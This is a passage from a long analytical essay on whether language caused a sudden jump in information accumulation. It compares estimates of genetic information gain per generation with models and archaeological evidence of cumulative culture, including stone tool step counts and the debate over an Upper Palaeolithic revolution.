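1. **Which measure rose?** It should be the accumulation rate. If the evidence is about transmission, stock or a trait, the claim also needs a reason to think that accumulation rose with it.
2. **By how much?** The answer should be a ratio between the rates before and after, with information counted the same way in both.
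3. **Over what time?** The length of the transition should be given both as a share of the earlier doubling time and in human generations.
4. **Did it last?** Börner and Dijkstra's rule for tipping events is a reasonable minimum: the new state must last at least as long as the transition into it.
5. **Could the method have produced the result?** An apparent acceleration should survive equal intervals, and an apparent event should have dates fine enough to rule out a slow change.

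## How fast natural selection adds information to genes

The size of any jump from genes to language depends on how fast genes were accumulating information beforehand. Geneticists and physicists have been calculating that rate since 1961, and their answers range from a few hundredths of a bit to several thousand bits per generation.

### How selection stores information

Suppose that one beetle in 1,024 carries a gene variant that makes it harder for birds to see. Its carriers leave more offspring, and after enough generations every beetle has the variant. At the start, a beetle picked at random had one chance in 1,024 of carrying it, so selection has made something universal that chance alone would have left rare. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, used this improbability as the measure of genetic information:

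information = −log₂(probability of arising by chance)

For the beetles, that is −log₂(1/1,024), or 10 bits. A variant that doesn't affect survival can also spread to every beetle by luck, but then the genes gain no information about what helps beetles survive.

### Kimura's cost for each bit

While a useful variant is spreading, most of the population still lacks it, so the population leaves fewer offspring than it would if everyone had it. Geneticists call this shortfall the substitution load. Kimura showed that the load determines how much information a population gains.

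*Selection As Noisy Channel*, an online tutorial, gives a short derivation. Let *s* be the advantage of carrying the variant and *p* the share of the population that has it. In each generation the load is about s(1 − p), and the share rises by about sp(1 − p). Dividing the first by the second gives a load of 1/p for each unit of increase in the share. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives

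total load = ∫ dp/p = −ln p₀

The advantage *s* has cancelled out. A very useful variant causes a heavy load for a short time and a slightly useful one a light load for a long time, but the totals are equal. The total is also Kimura's information, except that it uses natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693, converts it to bits:

bits per generation = load per generation ÷ 0.693

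Kimura took the load to be 0.199, so the population leaves about 18 per cent fewer offspring than one that already has the best variants. This gives a rate of 0.29 bits per generation, or one bit every three and a half generations. Kimura derived the load from a theoretical "principle of minimum genetic load" rather than from counts of animals, so the rate depends on that principle being correct.

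Kimura also estimated that higher animals have accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian, 500 million years ago. At 0.29 bits a generation, that takes about 350 million generations, so the estimate holds only if a generation lasts roughly a year. With human generations of 25 years, the same period would yield only about six million bits.

In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information*, McGee (2021) explains that the load is a cost compared with a population that is already perfectly adapted, and quotes the geneticist Joseph Felsenstein's remark that "natural selection is less efficient than divine intervention". McGee is replying to the many biologists who objected to calling the load a cost because a population that adapts is better off than one that doesn't.

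McGee also tested Kimura's equation on the bacterium *E. coli*, using four strains that grew at different speeds because of mutations in one gene. The fastest strain glowed green and the others red. McGee grew them together for 36 hours, counted them every four hours, and compared the information gained with the growth lost. The two totals did not match at first because Kimura had assumed constant growth rates, and the rates fluctuated even in a controlled laboratory. Once McGee compared each population with the fastest strain's actual growth in the same four hours, the totals converged in all nine experiments, however strong the selection was.

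The experiments support Kimura's equation for one strain replacing others in an asexual population. They do not show how many replacements can happen at the same time in a sexual species, which was the central question in the later dispute.

### The one-bit limit

In 1995 Robert Worden used the number of offspring to derive a limit on how fast selection can add information to genes, and he defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022). If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, only two of them survive to breed. Selection can therefore narrow the possibilities by at most a factor of N/2, which is log₂(N/2) bits. Four offspring per pair allow one bit per generation, and sixteen allow three. The limit applies to the whole species, however many pairs it contains.

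In the best-known version, *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that a mammalian gene pool can gain at most one bit per generation, because roughly half of each generation fails to breed. Assuming that removing each harmful mutation takes one death, Yudkowsky also calculated that selection could protect at most 25 megabytes of useful human DNA from copying errors.

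Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, but it did not give the expected result. According to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong, the mistake was probably overlooking that one death can remove many mutations, even if every mutation causes one death. The animals that die tend to carry more harmful mutations than average, and all of those mutations disappear with them. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought a rate of about one bit fitted the evidence.

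### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay had used similar reasoning in 1999 to challenge the speed limit. Worden describes MacKay's model in order to attack it. In the model, every genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is its number of good positions. In each generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

If each of the 10⁸ positions in a genome is set at random to good or bad, the average animal has 50 million good positions, with a standard deviation of 5,000. The fitter half of the population averages about 4,000 more good positions than the population as a whole, so one round of selection that keeps only that half gains about 4,000 bits.

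If the survivors reproduce by copying themselves, the gains soon shrink because the best genomes take over, the animals become nearly identical, and further gains depend on new mutations. MacKay found a limit of about one bit per generation in this case. If the survivors mate, their offspring inherit new mixtures of good and bad positions. This recombination restores most of the spread, so each round can gain nearly as much as the last, on the order of √G bits per generation.

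Worden calls the assumption about fitness "absurd". Cells rely on chains of chemical reactions in which every enzyme has to work, and an eye or a brain fails if one essential part is wrong. In such cases the contributions multiply, so a single zero makes the product zero. MacKay's model would also let a species get nearly all of its 10⁸ positions right within tens of thousands of generations, which is hard to believe of any real animal.

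Worden offers a more realistic example. Suppose a new sense organ requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of all 40 bits appearing together is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of four bits each. One animal in 16 has the right four bits for a stage by chance. With a 2 per cent advantage, this group grows to half the population in about 130 generations, and the next stage can then begin. The whole organ takes 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

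But this example follows only one trait. In a sexual species, a hundred such traits could spread at the same time in different parts of the genome, together adding three bits per generation. Worden concedes that the argument is not rigorous. Objecting to MacKay's model does not prove the one-bit limit, because a proof would have to show why gains in different parts of the genome cannot add up.

### A bound that allows for chance

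Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, derived a more general limit. They define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. Imagine running evolution many times from the same starting point. Let φ be the probability of an outcome without selection and ψ its probability with selection. The information is

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

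Suppose that, without selection, the four DNA letters would be equally likely at a given position. If selection makes the letter A every time, D is two bits. If selection only raises the probability of A to 40 per cent and lowers each of the others to 20 per cent, D is about 0.08 bits. A thousand such positions, varying independently, hold about 80 bits in total, even though none of them has a fixed letter.

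Hledík and colleagues then measure the cost of selection by how much animals differ in fitness:

C = Σ x w log₂ w

Here *x* is the share of each genetic type and *w* is its fitness relative to the average. If half the population fails to breed and the rest breed equally, C is one bit. If only the least fit 2 per cent fail to breed, C is about 0.03 bits. The bound on the gain is

gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

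where N is now the size of the population, and *k* is one for asexual species and two for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents.

Population size matters because each new animal's parentage is like a separate draw from a lottery. Selection biases every draw by C bits, and N draws can together add N times as much information, but only when the bias is weak. Take an asexual population of 100 in which one animal carries a new, useful variant. By luck alone, its descendants would take over one time in 100. If selection is so strong that only this animal can breed, the variant takes over in a single generation. The population gains log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, and C is also 6.6 bits. All 100 draws had the same result, so 99 of them added nothing. If selection raises the variant's chances only slightly, the population gains much less information, but C falls even faster. In the best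 case, this population gains 100 bits for each bit of C, compared with one bit under the strongest selection.

Hledík and colleagues say that earlier limits, including Kimura's and Worden's, were much too strict because they left out chance. In a model without chance, a useful variant always wins, so there is no way to represent selection that only improves a variant's odds.

Their simulations also partly answer Worden's objection to MacKay. One simulated 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad variant, and each good variant multiplied an animal's fitness by 1.01. Selection maintained 88 bits of information in a population of only 40, using 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. So weak selection can work efficiently when fitness effects multiply, provided that each effect is small. The simulation does not cover organs that fail when one part is missing, and it measured how much information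 selection could maintain, not how fast it could add more.

### Is one bit per generation the limit?

The one-bit limit is wrong as a general law. If half of each generation fails to breed, the cost of selection is at most one bit, but a sexual population of 10,000 could in principle gain up to 20,000 bits in that generation. Even a cost of 0.03 bits would allow a gain of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a species could fill a tenth of the human genome's raw capacity in a million generations.

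Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened. Some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and changes in the environment may have reversed earlier gains. Much of selection also removes new harmful mutations, which preserves existing information without adding more.

The real rate could therefore be about one bit or less. Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that "we don't actually see species gaining thousands of bits per generation". This is weak evidence, because a gain spread thinly over thousands of genes would be very hard to see. Hledík and colleagues say that biologists need to do more work before they can say how much information any real organism's genome contains, so nobody can yet check the rate against a known total.

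### The rate in years

At 25 years per generation, Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation comes to about 0.012 bits a year. Hawking's rate of one bit a year is about 86 times higher. It equals 25 bits per generation, which exceeds the one-bit limit but not the newer bound. Over the roughly four million years since human ancestors were apes, Kimura's rate would add about 46,000 bits. Using Hawking's figure for the information in a paperback, that would fill about six pages of a 250-page novel, whereas Hawking assumes enough change to fill one or two novels.

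Some of this gap may exist because the two authors count different things. If a copying error duplicates a useful gene of 1,000 letters, the genome gains up to 2,000 bits of working DNA, but selection only has to favour keeping the copy. In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky accepted that a limit on the information gained by selection does not limit how many letters change. Hawking's few million bits could be a count of changed letters.

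The table converts each rate to years and compares it with the rate for modern books. For books, it uses a million useful bits a year, the lowest rate that Hawking's claim implies. The one-bit limit and the last two rows describe what might be possible under certain assumptions, not what happened.

| Basis for the genetic rate | Bits per generation | Bits per year | Books faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
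| Worden's sense organ | 0.03 | 0.0012 | 800 million |
| Kimura | 0.29 | 0.012 | 86 million |
| One-bit limit | 1 | 0.04 | 25 million |
| Hawking | 25 | 1 | 1 million |
| Hledík and colleagues, at a cost of 0.03 | 600 | 24 | 42,000 |
| MacKay's model, 10⁸ positions | 4,000 | 160 | 6,000 |

The factor in the last column varies more than a hundred-thousandfold, even though the figure for books stays the same. Genes are far slower than modern publishing in every row, so the first step of the argument holds for that comparison.

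The uncertainty matters much more for early language, when people had less knowledge to build on. If the first speakers added 100 useful bits a year, they would have added information more than 8,000 times as fast as genes at Kimura's rate and 100 times as fast at Hawking's, but more slowly than genes at the rate in MacKay's model, which is probably far too high for any real species. Even without MacKay's figure, anyone who says that language multiplied the rate by a particular number has to say which genetic rate they started from.

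### The genetic rate has also changed

No single rate describes the history of life before language. At the same gain per generation, a species with one-year generations gains 25 times as much information per year as humans do. The bound of Hledík and colleagues also rises with population size. As McGee points out, a population that has fully adapted to a stable environment gains no more information until conditions change.

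Evolution can also exceed the long-run rate in short bursts. Worden imagines a mole-like animal that has lost its eyes because one gene switches off their growth, while the other genes for building eyes remain intact. If its descendants moved above ground, they could regain their eyes within a few generations. Yudkowsky suggests, however, that animals may have stopped accumulating information hundreds of millions of years ago and only replaced old adaptations with new ones since then. He based this partly on the calculation that failed, but also on the work of the biologist George Williams, who saw no reason to think mammals more complex than dinosaurs. If Yudkowsky is right, the net genetic rate just before language was close to zero, and dividing by it would make the jump look almost infinitely large.

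Sex may have caused the largest increase in this rate. In MacKay's model, recombination raises the possible rate from one bit per generation to thousands. Cells mixed their genes before sex existed. *Genome expansion in early eukaryotes drove the transition from lateral gene transfer* describes how the ancestors of cells with a nucleus probably took up loose DNA from their surroundings and spliced it into their own. Sex replaced this with a regular shuffling of whole genomes. Any increase in the rate would not have required a new channel, because the information still passed from parent to offspring in DNA.

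## When culture began to build on itself

Genes stopped being the only way to pass on information long before anyone spoke. Chimpanzees learn from one another how to use tools, and human ancestors were making stone tools 3.3 million years ago, about three million years before the date that Bentley and O'Brien give for language. Culture may therefore have been what first raised the rate of information transfer above that of genes, and language may only have raised it further. Whether this is so depends on when people began to add to what their parents knew, instead of forgetting much of it and working it out again.

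### The ratchet

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people build up over generations by social learning until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. Nobody could design an ocean-going canoe from nothing, but a builder who has learned to make a parent's canoe only has to improve it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and colleagues called this the ratchet effect, after a toothed wheel that can turn forwards but not back, because faithful copying preserves earlier inventions while people add new ones. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, they attributed this effect to humans but not to other apes.

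Some animals do improve their traditions. Paige's (2022) doctoral thesis, *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions*, distinguishes a core definition of cumulative culture from an extended one. Under the core definition, animals only have to improve a behaviour and learn the improved version from one another. The extended definition requires recipes of many dependent steps, which branch into separate traditions and later exchange parts. Migrating animals that refine their routes over generations meet the core definition, but they can't improve further once they reach the best route. Refining routes this way may not require much intelligence, since *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports the same effect in simulated travellers without sophisticated communication.

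Chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, come closer to the extended definition. They fray the end of a stick into a brush and use it to fish for termites. Paige counts six steps in making and maintaining the tool. Young chimpanzees can make the brush by about age four, but few ever master the entire procedure, which includes punching a hole in the nest with a different stick.

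Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such cases that neither accumulation nor faithful copying is special to humans. Humpback whale songs, for instance, spread between groups and become more complex over time, as ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) explains. Morgan and Feldman considered seven other ways in which human culture might differ and settled on its open-endedness. Animal cultures affect a few crucial behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures cover an ever-growing range, from clothing to storytelling, in the examples given in The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*

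This dispute is partly about definitions, since Paige also finds clear evidence of the extended kind of cumulative culture only in modern humans. How fast culture accumulates depends on both faithful copying and open-endedness. Whales that copied songs perfectly would still gain little if their range of songs were limited, in Szathmáry's sense, and an unlimited range wouldn't help them if they forgot songs as fast as they learned them.

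### A threshold for growth

A simple equation shows how copying and invention combine. Suppose that one generation knows K things and passes on a share *f* of them, which is the fidelity. For each thing the old generation knew, the new one makes *b* discoveries that build on existing knowledge. It also makes *c* discoveries from scratch. It then knows

K′ = (f + b)K + c

Suppose a band makes ten discoveries from scratch in each generation. If it also learns 85 per cent of what its elders know and adds five discoveries for every hundred things they knew, f + b is 0.9. Its stock of knowledge climbs to 100 things and stops there, because at that size each generation forgets 15 things, finds five by building on the rest and ten from scratch. The table shows what happens to bands that start with nothing and differ only in f + b.

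| f + b | Stock after 100 generations (2,500 years) | Stock after 1,000 generations (25,000 years) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 100 | Stays at 100 |
| 0.99 | 634 | 1,000 | Stays at 1,000 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 10,000 | Gains 10 a generation |
| 1.01 | 1,705 | 21 million | Doubles about every 70 generations |

The stock levels off at c/(1 − f − b) if f + b is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The threshold is sharp in the algebra, but nobody living through the crossing would notice it. At 1.01, doubling takes about 1,750 years, and after 100 generations the band just above the threshold knows less than three times as much as the band just below it. An archaeologist with a few sites from each period might see no difference.

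A population can also have cumulative culture without crossing the threshold. The band that stops at 100 has cumulative culture because it knows ten times as much as one generation could discover from scratch, but its accumulation rate is zero. If its f + b then rose from 0.90 to 0.99, the stock would grow tenfold over a few thousand years and stop again. Lasting growth would start only if f + b rose past 1.

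Fidelity can't exceed 1, so growth requires *b* to exceed the share of knowledge that each generation loses. A population that loses 15 per cent needs 15 new discoveries for every hundred things it knows to offset the loss, while one that loses 1 per cent needs only one. Discoveries from scratch raise the level at which the stock of knowledge settles, but don't affect whether it settles.

More detailed published models support the same conclusion. In Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland's 2012 model, small improvements in copying fidelity were enough to start accumulation, and invention from scratch had little effect. When copying is poor, learners have to reinvent much of each skill, and *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* points out that the time and effort this takes limit how much they can know.

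In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) simulated the joint evolution of brain size and ways of learning, and found a threshold. When the simulated animals already learned mainly from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once the fidelity of social learning passed 0.85. When the animals started out learning mostly by themselves, which is more plausible, fidelity had to be almost perfect. The researchers deliberately made the conditions hard for social learning, so they warn that the result may be exaggerated. But such a barrier would help explain why cumulative culture is so rare despite being so useful.

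Language is only one of the things that could have lifted a population over such a barrier. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists it among several early improvements to fidelity, along with shared attention, tolerance of others and the ability to guess their thoughts. Later ones include teaching and breaking a skill into simpler steps. Laboratory studies suggest that at least some of these can work without speech. In a typical experiment, each person in a chain makes a paper aeroplane, a basket or a hand-axe, and the next person learns from what they did. Improvements are more likely to build up when people can teach or talk, according to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, but they can also build up when people copy whatever worked best without understanding why.

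The equation treats *f* as fixed, though *f* probably changes with the stock of knowledge. Mesoudi (2011) argued in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* that the more there is to learn, the more time each generation has to spend learning it. Fidelity then falls as knowledge grows, and growth stops when catching up takes all of people's time. Knowledge can also make learning easier, for instance by improving the food supply and leaving people more time. In *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, that kind of feedback can make growth accelerate, or create two stable levels of knowledge under the same conditions. Two populations with identical brains and surroundings could then remain at very different levels, and a single chance event could permanently raise or lower one to the other's level.

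### Population size and loss

A new channel is not the only thing that could push a population past the threshold. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which the number of learners decides whether a skill improves. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount *α*, but copies vary by an amount *β*, and in a large group someone will probably outdo the original by luck or insight. That person becomes the model for the next generation. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

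−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

If *α* is seven times *β*, the break-even point is about 620 people. A group of 500 slowly loses the skill, and a group of 1,000 slowly improves it. Adding people brings diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in group size adds only 2.3*β* to the change in skill per generation. A group that stays at one size above the break-even point improves by the same amount each generation, so its growth is linear rather than exponential.

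Henrich designed the model to explain why Tasmanians lost skills. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from Australia at the end of the last ice age, and on Henrich's account the islanders later gave up bone tools and other techniques because their population was too small to maintain every skill. In 2009 Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas extended the model to many linked groups and used it to explain gains in skills. They calculated from genetic estimates that Europe about 45,000 years ago was as densely populated as sub-Saharan Africa had been when similar behaviour first appeared there. Their argument is a more formal version of Bentley and O'Brien's explanation for the European burst of art.

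In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), the philosopher Krist Vaesen objected to this new use, pointing out that when the question is about gains, assuming everyone can find and copy the most skilled person makes a larger population look more beneficial than it may have been. The same assumption is cautious for studying loss, since a group that loses a skill even then would surely lose it if people copied someone less skilled. In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues added that the archaeological and ethnographic evidence did not support the link with population size either.

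Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, tested what happens when the parts of a skill depend on one another. In toolmaking, for example, preparing the edge of a stone differently may help only if the toolmaker also changes the angle of the blow. They represented a skill as a string of ones and zeros, and made each digit's contribution to the skill depend on a chosen number of the others. Simulated populations of 10 and 500 people then copied the best strings they could find, with occasional errors, for 100 generations.

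The large population did better when skills were simple. When skills had more elements or connections, or when copying produced more errors, it lost its consistent advantage. It still produced the best individuals, but they stood out less, so learners often copied worse ones. Errors also destroyed good combinations before anyone could build on them. If a skill has ten parts and each has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, only about 60 per cent of learners will copy it all correctly.

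The pattern of contact between groups may matter as much as their size. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, emphasise that hunter-gatherers often move between camps and live with many non-relatives, which can bring together ideas from separate groups. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a study of simulated populations, found that increased contact could cause a large burst of new culture without any change in how people learn.

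Bursts of invention may not need even that. In a 2015 model by Oren Kolodny, Nicole Creanza and Marcus Feldman, people wait a long time for a rare invention, which then opens the way to a cluster of related ones. Once someone has a bow, for example, quivers and better arrows may soon follow. In *Game-Changing Innovations* (2016), Kolodny and colleagues write that this model is less likely to explain the largest upheavals, and propose that those came from inventions that changed the conditions of cultural evolution itself. The bow and its accessories would add to the stock of inventions once, but something that helped people pass on knowledge more accurately or live together in larger numbers would change the rate of accumulation for as long as it lasted.

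### How fast artefacts change

These models show what could have happened. The widest comparison of measured rates of change in culture and biology is still Perreault's. It covers 573 rates for features of artefacts, such as the width of spear points, the thickness of pots and the length of longhouses, and 503 rates for the bodies of living and fossil animals. Because both kinds of rate show the interval effect, Perreault fitted a separate line to each and compared them at equal intervals.

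| Time between measurements | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animal bodies | Ratio of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.4% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

Culture changed faster than bodies did, but the size of the gap depends on the interval over which change is measured. When the interval was ten times as long, the measured rate fell about fourfold for artefacts and sixfold for bodies. The rate would fall about threefold for a random walk and tenfold for a zigzag around a fixed point. Artefacts therefore seem more likely than bodies to wander away from their starting point rather than turn back towards it.

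Perreault also recalculated the rates per generation, using 20 years for humans, because mice and finches have many generations in the time that people have one. By that measure, culture changed faster than biology over every interval. Culture allows a long-lived, slow-maturing species to change as quickly as a short-lived one.

The sixfold difference is far smaller than Hawking's ratio of at least a million between books and genes, but Perreault's rates measure trait change, not accumulation. Perreault suspects that the sample leaves out some of the fastest changes, because archaeologists may mistake a rapid change of style for the arrival of a different people. The study supports the view that human culture changes faster than bodies do, but its artefacts, which include window glass and clay pipes, come from people who could speak, so it can't show whether this was true before language.

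### Counting the steps in a stone tool

Only stone tools go back far enough to show when culture began to build on itself. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared how many steps toolmakers used in different periods. Steps include striking with a hard hammer, turning the stone, preparing its edge and grinding it. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, defined 33 such steps and recorded which ones appeared in published descriptions of tools from 100 sites.

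To recognise cumulative culture, they also needed to know how complex a tool can be without it. They looked at chimpanzees, which use two steps to crack nuts and six for a termite brush, and at people who had never worked stone. They also used an experiment in which the archaeologists Mark Moore and Yinika Perston struck flakes from places chosen at random. Without planning beyond the next blow, Moore and Perston produced objects that looked like hand-axes and a sequence of up to five steps that resembled an advanced way of preparing stone.

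The figures for each period come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) and Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*.

| Tools | Steps |
|---|---|
| Baseline without cumulative culture | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

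A roughly 10,000-year-old blade from Finland took 19 steps to make, by Scientific American's count. From these figures, Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors probably relied on cumulative culture by at least 600,000 years ago.

The makers of the oldest stone tools may not have had to learn the technique from anyone else. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022), in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*, argue that people can rediscover the early methods on their own. Others reply that making such tools took so much time, effort and risk that toolmakers must have learned from experts. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* (2025) finds this argument weak.

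Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for evidence that toolmakers had ever lost the skill. They examined the dates of 91 African sites of the Oldowan, the earliest widespread kind of stone toolmaking, and found four notable gaps of about 90,000 to 180,000 years. None was surprisingly long, at the usual 5 per cent level, given the spacing of the sites before or after it. From this and earlier studies, they infer that toolmaking continued in Africa from about 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago.

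But a test based on gaps this long can't detect a shorter loss. A region could have had no toolmakers for 10,000 years, or 400 generations, and the dates would be the same. Key and colleagues also accept that people could have repeatedly lost the technique and reinvented it. Even if the tradition was continuous, as they argue, it shows high fidelity with almost no growth. In terms of the equation, the first toolmakers could have stayed below the threshold for well over a million years.

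### Did accumulation speed up 600,000 years ago?

The date of 600,000 years ago is less certain than the table suggests. In the thesis that preceded the paper, Paige used much the same baselines and placed the start of cumulative culture at about two million years ago. Toolmakers at Nyabusosi in Uganda were already using seven steps about 1.8 million years ago, one more than chimpanzees use. The later paper uses a stricter test, which requires tools to be significantly more complex than the baseline, so a single extra step is not enough.

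Paige's thesis also estimated when toolmakers began to add steps faster. In the unadjusted data, the 90 per cent range was 40,000 to 740,000 years ago. But the sample contained only 12 toolmaking sequences from before 770,000 years ago and 44 from after it, and a larger sample is more likely to include an unusually long sequence. When Paige allowed for errors in the dates and counts and reduced the number of recent sites to match the early ones, the range covered nearly the entire 3.3 million years. The change was still most likely to have happened in the last million years, but Paige could no longer rule out other times.

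The published dataset also has nothing from Asia, South America or West Africa. It does not record how many objects each site produced, which matters because rare steps are easier to find in a large collection. An earlier paper, *Complexity and technological evolution*, had argued that no existing dataset could properly test whether technology becomes more complex over time.

If there was a speed-up, it was fast only compared with what came before. Once Paige allowed for errors in the data, the longest sequence grew by 0.4 to 7.7 steps per 100,000 years after the change. At the upper end, that is one new step every 13,000 years, or about 500 generations, which is too slow for anyone to have noticed in a lifetime.

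Choosing one of 33 steps takes about five bits, so if the longest sequence grew from seven steps to 19 between 600,000 and 10,000 years ago, it gained roughly 60 bits. Over the same period, genes would have gained some 7,000 bits at Kimura's rate of 0.012 bits a year. To match that, people would have needed more than a hundred skills that grew as much as this one. They may well have had them, because the count leaves out where to find good stone and how hard to hit it, as well as everything people knew about plants, animals, wood and hides. But the stone record alone doesn't show that culture overtook genes.

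Six hundred thousand years is 24,000 generations. In the threshold model, if f + b had been only 1.001 throughout, the stock would have grown by a factor of more than 20 billion. At 1.0001, it would have grown elevenfold. So if people crossed the threshold 600,000 years ago, they either stayed extremely close to it for most of that time or repeatedly lost most of their gains.

The increase in steps seems to be older than *Homo sapiens*. In Paige's thesis, Neanderthals and their close relatives used between 9 and 13 steps, with a median of 10.5, while modern humans before 12,000 years ago used between 7 and 15, with a median of 10. The comparison rests on only 6 sequences for Neanderthals and their relatives and 11 for modern humans. If it holds up, both groups probably inherited the ability from a common ancestor.

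That would put cumulative toolmaking several hundred thousand years before the dates Bentley and O'Brien cite for language, though language might be older than they think. Alex Mesoudi told Scientific American that complex toolmaking may have required language, or that the two may have developed together. Mesoudi also thought ropes, nets and wooden structures could have been part of cumulative culture even earlier, since they would have left no trace.

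The pace of cultural change may also have depended on genes. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) describes how hands and tools could have changed together. About 500,000 years ago, for example, toolmakers began to prepare the edge of a stone before striking it, which takes a more forceful grip than earlier ways of handling stone. They may not have been able to do this until their hands were nearly modern. If people had to wait for a genetic change before they could use a new technique, the rate of genetic change still limited culture.

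Key's dates don't show a single moment of change either. Systematic bone toolmaking appears by 1.5 million years ago, barbed bone points and secure evidence of fire by about 800,000 years ago, and wooden structures by at least 400,000 years ago. By about 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in southern and eastern Africa were using the Levallois technique, shaping a stone so that one blow would remove a planned flake.

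### The revolution of 45,000 years ago

The best-known candidate for a sudden break is much later. In Europe, the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, began about 45,000 years ago. According to Powell's group, quoted by Querbes and colleagues, it came with realistic art, body decoration, musical instruments, ivory carvings, better hunting gear, and stone carried over longer distances. Many researchers have interpreted elaborate objects from about 70,000 to 50,000 years ago as a sign that the modern mind had arrived, according to *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition*. On that view, a change in the brain, perhaps one that made full language possible, set off a revolution.

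The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected this in their 2000 paper *The revolution that wasn't*. They argued that the innovations in the supposed package were separate, and that most had appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier, at different times and places. The change in Europe looked like a revolution because researchers had studied Europe most and because modern humans arrived there late, bringing much of this knowledge with them.

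If McBrearty and Brooks are right, the European burst may have been a step in level, not a jump. Later work has also weakened the idea of a revolution within Europe and western Asia. Discover Magazine's *Stone Tools Question the Evolution of Ancient Human Culture and Technology* describes a study of how productively people used stone during the transition. The study's findings contradicted the idea that modern humans prevailed over Neanderthals because of a sudden development.

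Paige's thesis contains further evidence against a break in stone technology at this date. Paige also counted how many of 21 kinds of tool and worked stone were present at each of 1,195 sites. No site, earlier or later, had more than Twin Rivers in Zambia, where people left 17 of the 21 about 200,000 years ago. But a later site could have had at most four more, and the list omits painting, music and carved ivory, which are the main evidence for a revolution.

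In 2023 Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence again and found that it fit steady growth no better than a revolution. Innovations appeared in some regions and not others, lasted for different lengths of time and often disappeared. There were also long periods with little change. The Still Bay spear points of southern Africa, for example, which Key dates to between 77,000 and 70,000 years ago, were made with a sophisticated technique that lasted only a few thousand years.

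The threshold model predicts scattered gains and losses for small populations close to the break-even point, where a drought or the death of a few experts can push f + b below 1. Scerri and Will think it took many millennia before there were enough connected people for the ratchet to hold. If they are right, and if people were already speaking 100,000 to 200,000 years ago, people had language long before their knowledge began to grow reliably.

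## Whether language arrived at once, and what it added

The second step of the argument claims that language appeared suddenly and that it made knowledge accumulate faster. Either could be true without the other. A mutation could have given people grammar within a few generations without changing their tools for another 50,000 years. Language could also have developed over a million years, speeding up accumulation a little at every stage.

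### The case for a single step

The linguist Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick make the best-known argument for a sudden origin, most fully in their book *Why Only Us* (2016). They think that language arose through a single mutation in one person. Biologists call the appearance of a new trait in one large step saltation.

Berwick and Chomsky start from a very small definition of language. They hold that its core is an operation called Merge, which combines two units into one. From *the* and *apples* it makes {the, apples}. Because the result is itself a unit, Merge can combine it with *ate* to make {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues, 2014), a shorter version of the case that Berwick and Chomsky helped write, argues that Merge and a general need for efficient computation explain much of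 human grammar. On this view, language is mainly a system for thinking, and speech and signing are ways of expressing the results.

They infer from this definition that nobody can have half of Merge, because a mind either can reuse its own output or can't. Adding sentences to a finite list one at a time never makes the list infinite. Berwick and Chomsky wrote in the book that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield".

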